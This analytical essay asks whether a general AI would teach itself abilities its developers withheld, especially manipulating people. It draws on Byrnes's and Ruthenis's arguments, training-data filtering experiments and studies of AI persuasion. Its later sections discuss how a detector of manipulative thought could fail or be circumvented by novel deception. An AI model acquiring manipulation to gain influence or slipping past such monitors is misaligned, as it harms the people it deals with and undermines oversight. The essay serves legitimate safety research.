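The engineer Eric Drexler thinks that advanced AI could consist of many specialised services. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that companies are automating AI research, and that this would let them produce a new service whenever somebody needs one. In his account, the general ability is the ability to develop new services. Together, these services could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could, without any single system having broad abilities and long-term goals of its own.

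The writer Gwern Branwen had argued against this kind of view in 2016. He expected systems that act on their own to outperform tools that wait for instructions, partly because such systems can choose what to compute and learn next. Recent systems combine parts of both views. When GPT-6 Astra wrote its own programs to get through a maze, it created specialised tools as Drexler expected, but a single general model decided what to build and when to use it. Drexler could reply that coordinating tools is just another service with a limited task and budget, which is true of a maze but less obviously true of an agent that runs a project for months.

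Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, goes further than Drexler and denies that general intelligence exists. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast in December 2025 that people only seem general to themselves. His example was chess, which he says people are bad at because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise somewhat, but argues that the brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He finds it remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

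Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, answered Hassabis in their 2026 paper. They doubt that the brain has this unlimited ability even in principle. Even if it did, they say, it wouldn't matter much, because people have limited time, memory and attention and can learn only a tiny share of all possible tasks. This objection is fair because Hassabis's argument, like Bostrom's idea of indirect reach, sets no time limit.

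The paper proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a goal for AI research in place of general intelligence. A system with this ability could learn to outperform people at anything they can do, as well as to do useful tasks they can't. The proposed measure is how quickly the system learns. But a system that can quickly learn almost any useful task is very close to what many people mean by a general one. The paper acknowledges that its definition resembles that of the AI researcher François Chollet and objects mainly to his use of the word "general".

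LeCun and Hassabis also disagree less about current technology than their exchange suggests. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both men doubted that large language models would lead to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called the systems of the time "nowhere near" it. They still disagree partly about how to count the tools that a mind makes for itself. LeCun is right that people are poor at chess if they have to choose every move unaided. But people also wrote Stockfish, and Hassabis counts inventions like that as evidence of general intelligence.

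## Whether a general AI would rebuild an ability it was denied

An AI that can write a chess engine when it needs one might also be able to build an ability that its developers deliberately left out. Some AI safety researchers expect this to happen with the ability to manipulate people.

### The argument

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines an AI made of many parts, one of which is for manipulating people. Its developers switch that part off or make it give wrong answers. But the AI also needs what Byrnes calls a "core of generality", a part that can teach itself skills nobody planned for, such as repairing a machine that doesn't exist yet. He thinks this core would learn to manipulate people from scratch, and he sees no way to prevent it. He compares this to how, in his view, some autistic people learn to model others the way they would learn to fix a car engine, whereas most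 people also use specialised social instincts.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, thinks an AI could rebuild a missing ability better than a person could. He guesses that in most people, a small social success, such as making somebody smile, automatically strengthens the thinking that led to it. He guesses that this effect is weaker in autistic people, so they have to work out social rules by reasoning, memorise them and learn when to apply them. In his view, they remain at a disadvantage because people can't directly rewrite their own intuitions, but an AI might be able to.

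Byrnes describes his account of autism as controversial and as his own opinion, and Ruthenis calls his a "half-educated guess". Researchers still dispute whether autistic people lack theory of mind.

Neither of them sets the argument out step by step, but it needs roughly these premises:

1. The AI has a general ability to learn new skills, including ones its developers didn't plan for.
2. This general ability is enough to learn how to manipulate people.
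3. The AI has a motive to learn it, because influence over people helps with almost any goal.
4. The AI can get the information and feedback that it needs to learn.
5. The developers can't block this learning without losing the general ability that makes the AI useful.

If all five are true, an AI without the ability to manipulate people will sooner or later acquire it.

### How the premises compare with the human record

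Ruthenis defends the first premise by treating general intelligence as all or nothing. He compares it to Turing-completeness in computer science. A machine is Turing-complete if it could carry out any possible calculation, given enough time and memory. Very simple machines can pass this threshold, and a machine that falls short of it can't make up the difference by being fast. Ruthenis thinks minds have a similar threshold, which humans have passed. On this view, any AI that can invent new mathematics could also invent deception, and an AI that can't do either isn't much use.

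Critics replied that ordinary computers became Turing-complete decades ago without becoming intelligent. The comparison also leaves out time, as does Bostrom's idea of indirect reach. All ordinary people are past the proposed threshold, yet they differ enormously in what they learn in a lifetime. Another critic noted that mathematicians are diagnosed with autism more often than other people, which suggests that someone can be technically brilliant without being good at deceiving. One reply was that a mathematician who hates lying may still be very good at the logic of it, such as working out everything a false story implies. Both points could be true, because keeping a story consistent takes reasoning, while noticing that the listener has stopped believing it may take a different ability.

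Evidence from humans only partly supports the second premise. General ability helped people with a deficit, but usually left them short of those with the dedicated skill, as in autistic adults' conversations and late learners' grammar. An AI would not share all the causes of this shortfall. Much of the human difficulty was slowness, but an AI that exchanges written messages can reason at length before the other person notices a delay. It also doesn't get tired, although the reasoning still costs money. Its advantage would be smaller in a live conversation, where tone and expression change from one second to the next.

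Ruthenis's point about intuitions is partly right about people. Someone with dyslexia can't decide to process speech sounds normally, and training reduces face blindness only a little. But practice turns reasoning into habit, as it does for typists, so people can change their intuitions slowly and indirectly. Today's language models can write a rule in their notes, but the rule never becomes a habit, because using a model doesn't retrain it. One of Ruthenis's critics reasonably asked how current training methods could ever give part of a network the ability to rewrite the rest. An AI that helps to train its successor might manage something similar, but its developers would have a chance to check what it was teaching.

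The third premise concerns motive. People who compensate usually have a strong reason, such as loneliness or the need to keep a job. Byrnes expects an AI to learn to manipulate people because this would help with whatever else it was trying to do, not because it would want to manipulate them for its own sake. But a skill can be useful for almost any goal without being worth the effort of learning. A system that spends each day on short tasks that nobody opposes would gain little from learning to manipulate people, just as writing a chess engine isn't worthwhile for a single move. The premise is more plausible for a system that pursues one goal for months and repeatedly meets opposition from people.

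The fourth premise concerns feedback, which people often lacked, for example in face blindness. Someone learning to manipulate people would also lack feedback, because a stranger who stops replying doesn't explain why. An AI that talks with millions of people could have a great advantage here, but only if something records how the conversations turned out and uses the results to change the system. Its developers currently control most of that process.

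The fifth premise is hard to compare with anything in the human record, because nobody designs a person's brain. Byrnes considers three things developers could do: switch off the part of the AI that manipulates people, keep the AI from learning that there are people to manipulate, or change what it wants. Switching off a part is difficult in language models, which don't keep each ability in a separate place. Experiments in keeping information from an AI have had more success, although they removed scientific knowledge rather than social skill.

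### Models trained without a body of knowledge

Developers can test whether a language model's general ability and other knowledge make up for a gap by removing everything on one subject from its training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that might be relevant to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. One model saw the unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, between 8 and 9 per cent of the total. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones.

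O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless knowledge. The set had a serious flaw, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, while random guessing scores 25 per cent. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

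The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers found no loss on tests of common sense, reading or general knowledge outside biology, so the models' remaining general ability did not make up for what was filtered out. But the models were small, and the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one got about half of the original questions right. All the models were also the same size, so the experiment can't show whether a more capable model would compensate better.

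Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed medicine from the training data, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to leave biology intact. Their main method removed single words and phrases instead of whole documents. An article about growing vegetables in water might mention that doing so reduces the risk of food poisoning. A document filter has to keep or drop the whole article, but a finer filter can hide the medical phrase and keep the rest. Models can learn from such brief mentions. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from the occasional French sentences quoted in its English training text.

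The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model that had used one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to cutting the computation to one-thirtieth. The first model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Answering common health questions, it called bone cysts a type of bacteria. It did slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology, but about as well in other sciences and the humanities.

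### Whether larger models fill the gap

Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size. If general ability could rebuild what is missing, the gap should have shrunk. The result counts against the argument, but less than it seems to, because the filtered models also got better at predicting medical text as they grew, though more slowly than the unfiltered ones.

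A calculation with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose a model's error on medical text is proportional to C^(−0.10) without filtering and to C^(−0.05) with it, where C is the computation used in training. Multiplying C by 100 divides the filtered model's error by 100^0.05, or about 1.26. An unfiltered model gets the same improvement from only ten times as much computation, since 10^0.10 is also about 1.26. The filtered model's knowledge of medicine has improved, but the ratio of the computation it needs to what an unfiltered model needs for the same error has grown tenfold.

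The finding about size also rests entirely on how well the models predicted text, because even without filtering, the smaller ones were too weak for the exam questions to be informative. Rathi and Radford accept that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a great deal from the few medical passages the filter misses. The strongest current models are far larger than any in either experiment.

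To compensate for a missing ability, a system must first notice that it is missing, and another of their results bears on this. A simple test of the filtered models' internal activity could distinguish medical words from other words almost as well as in an unfiltered model, but it was worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. The models seem to have kept enough information to recognise the subject they hadn't learned. When the researchers trained models to refuse medical questions, the model with the medical words removed learned to do so better than the unfiltered one. A system with access to a library could use the same information to decide what to look up.

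### Missing facts and missing skills

O'Brien and colleagues also gave their models questions together with a passage that contained the answer, and the filtered models then did well. The filter had removed facts but left the models able to read a passage and apply it.

This is what one would expect, because reasoning can't produce most facts. However intelligent people are, they can't work out the name of a street in Ghent without a map or a visit. The filtered models couldn't look up the information they lacked, so the experiments tested whether general ability can replace missing information, not whether a system would go and find it. They provide little evidence about Byrnes's core of generality, which could presumably search, experiment and ask questions.

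A skill is different because a learner can often put it together from parts. Someone who has never negotiated a price can still use ordinary knowledge about people to reason that the seller wants the sale, that she may have other buyers, and that walking away might bring her price down. To keep a model from learning the skill, developers would have to remove that knowledge too. It appears in novels, advertisements, court reports and family letters, so removing it would leave hardly any text written by people. Byrnes made a similar objection to hiding the existence of people from an AI. He thinks some information would leak through, and he doesn't know what useful work such an AI could do.

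Filtering has worked less well for other researchers, who removed abusive and otherwise harmful text from the training data but sometimes got models that were easier to misuse than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which need no precise knowledge. Manipulation probably falls between the two, since blackmail requires a particular fact about the victim while flattery requires almost no facts.

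### Where AI persuasion comes from

Persuasion is a useful contrast to the filtering experiments because developers haven't kept AI systems from learning it. It overlaps with manipulation but differs from it, since a person can persuade someone with true and relevant facts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

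The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them, and the best could win £1,000. Forty-three later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw how persuasive each of their earlier conversations had been.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
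|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI also raised more money. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to fundraisers who had worked for a company that used to collect for the charity increased it by 7 pence. But five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

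Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Groups that made more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate.

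But the number of claims is only part of the explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' average by 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent, which implies an increase from about three claims per conversation to fewer than five. They therefore matched the slowed-down AI with less than half as many claims, perhaps because they chose or timed their arguments better. If so, the AI at full speed was making up for weaker choice or timing by making more claims, much as older typists make up for slow fingers by looking further ahead.

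None of this shows whether the ability came from general reasoning or from training on human text. An earlier and more informative study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 people talk with one of 19 language models. Among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, ten times as much computation in the original training added about 1.8 points of persuasion. Larger models may be more persuasive because they reason better, but they also know more facts, so the result doesn't separate the two explanations.

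Three other results suggest that strong general reasoning wasn't necessary. A model with only 8 billion parameters shifted opinions by about 6 points, similar to what people achieved in the later study, although the two studies aren't strictly comparable. Information about the listener, such as age, politics and reasons for the original opinion, added less than half a point on average, so the models didn't need to understand the particular person very well. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than telling it to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values.

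The most likely explanation is that the models learned facts, arguments and fluent writing from human text, and that persuading someone in a short written exchange mostly requires these. Reasoning may help them choose what to say. Nobody has tested this by training a model without persuasive writing, and it would be hard to decide which texts to leave out. Persuading someone over weeks, or deceiving a suspicious colleague, may depend much more on reasoning about what the other person believes.

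If this explanation is right, AI persuasion isn't an example of a system rebuilding a missing ability, because the ability was never missing. Byrnes and Ruthenis worry that a very advanced AI would recover the skill, but a small model from 2024 already had much of it, so developers would still struggle to leave it out. Filtering might at least weaken persuasion on particular subjects. A model that misclassifies bone cysts as bacteria would have trouble arguing well about health policy, but not about an unrelated subject such as trains.

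Feedback made the models more persuasive too. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. Using it to choose among at least 12 replies made the openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive. Coaching had improved the debaters by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance. An AI can therefore benefit from far more practice than any person could get, but here the researchers, not the models, collected the ratings and set up the training.

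### Changing the motive instead

Byrnes considers the third option, changing what the AI wants, the most promising. He suggests a detector that responds whenever the AI manipulates someone or thinks about doing so, and makes the AI drop the thought. He believes this happens in some autistic people, who find manipulation so unpleasant that they hardly ever do it, even when it would help them. But disliking manipulation doesn't remove the ability to do it. Someone who hates lying may still invent a careful story to protect a refugee from the police.

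Byrnes thinks developers could build a detector that mostly works, but it may be impossible to build one that always works. Ruthenis adds that a detector designed for familiar forms of deception might miss a new form that the AI devised itself.

The detector would also have to learn from labelled examples, and people may label them poorly. In the 2026 study, participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" barely correlated with how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (0.05). Developers could have experts check the facts instead, but this would miss a manipulator who says only true things.
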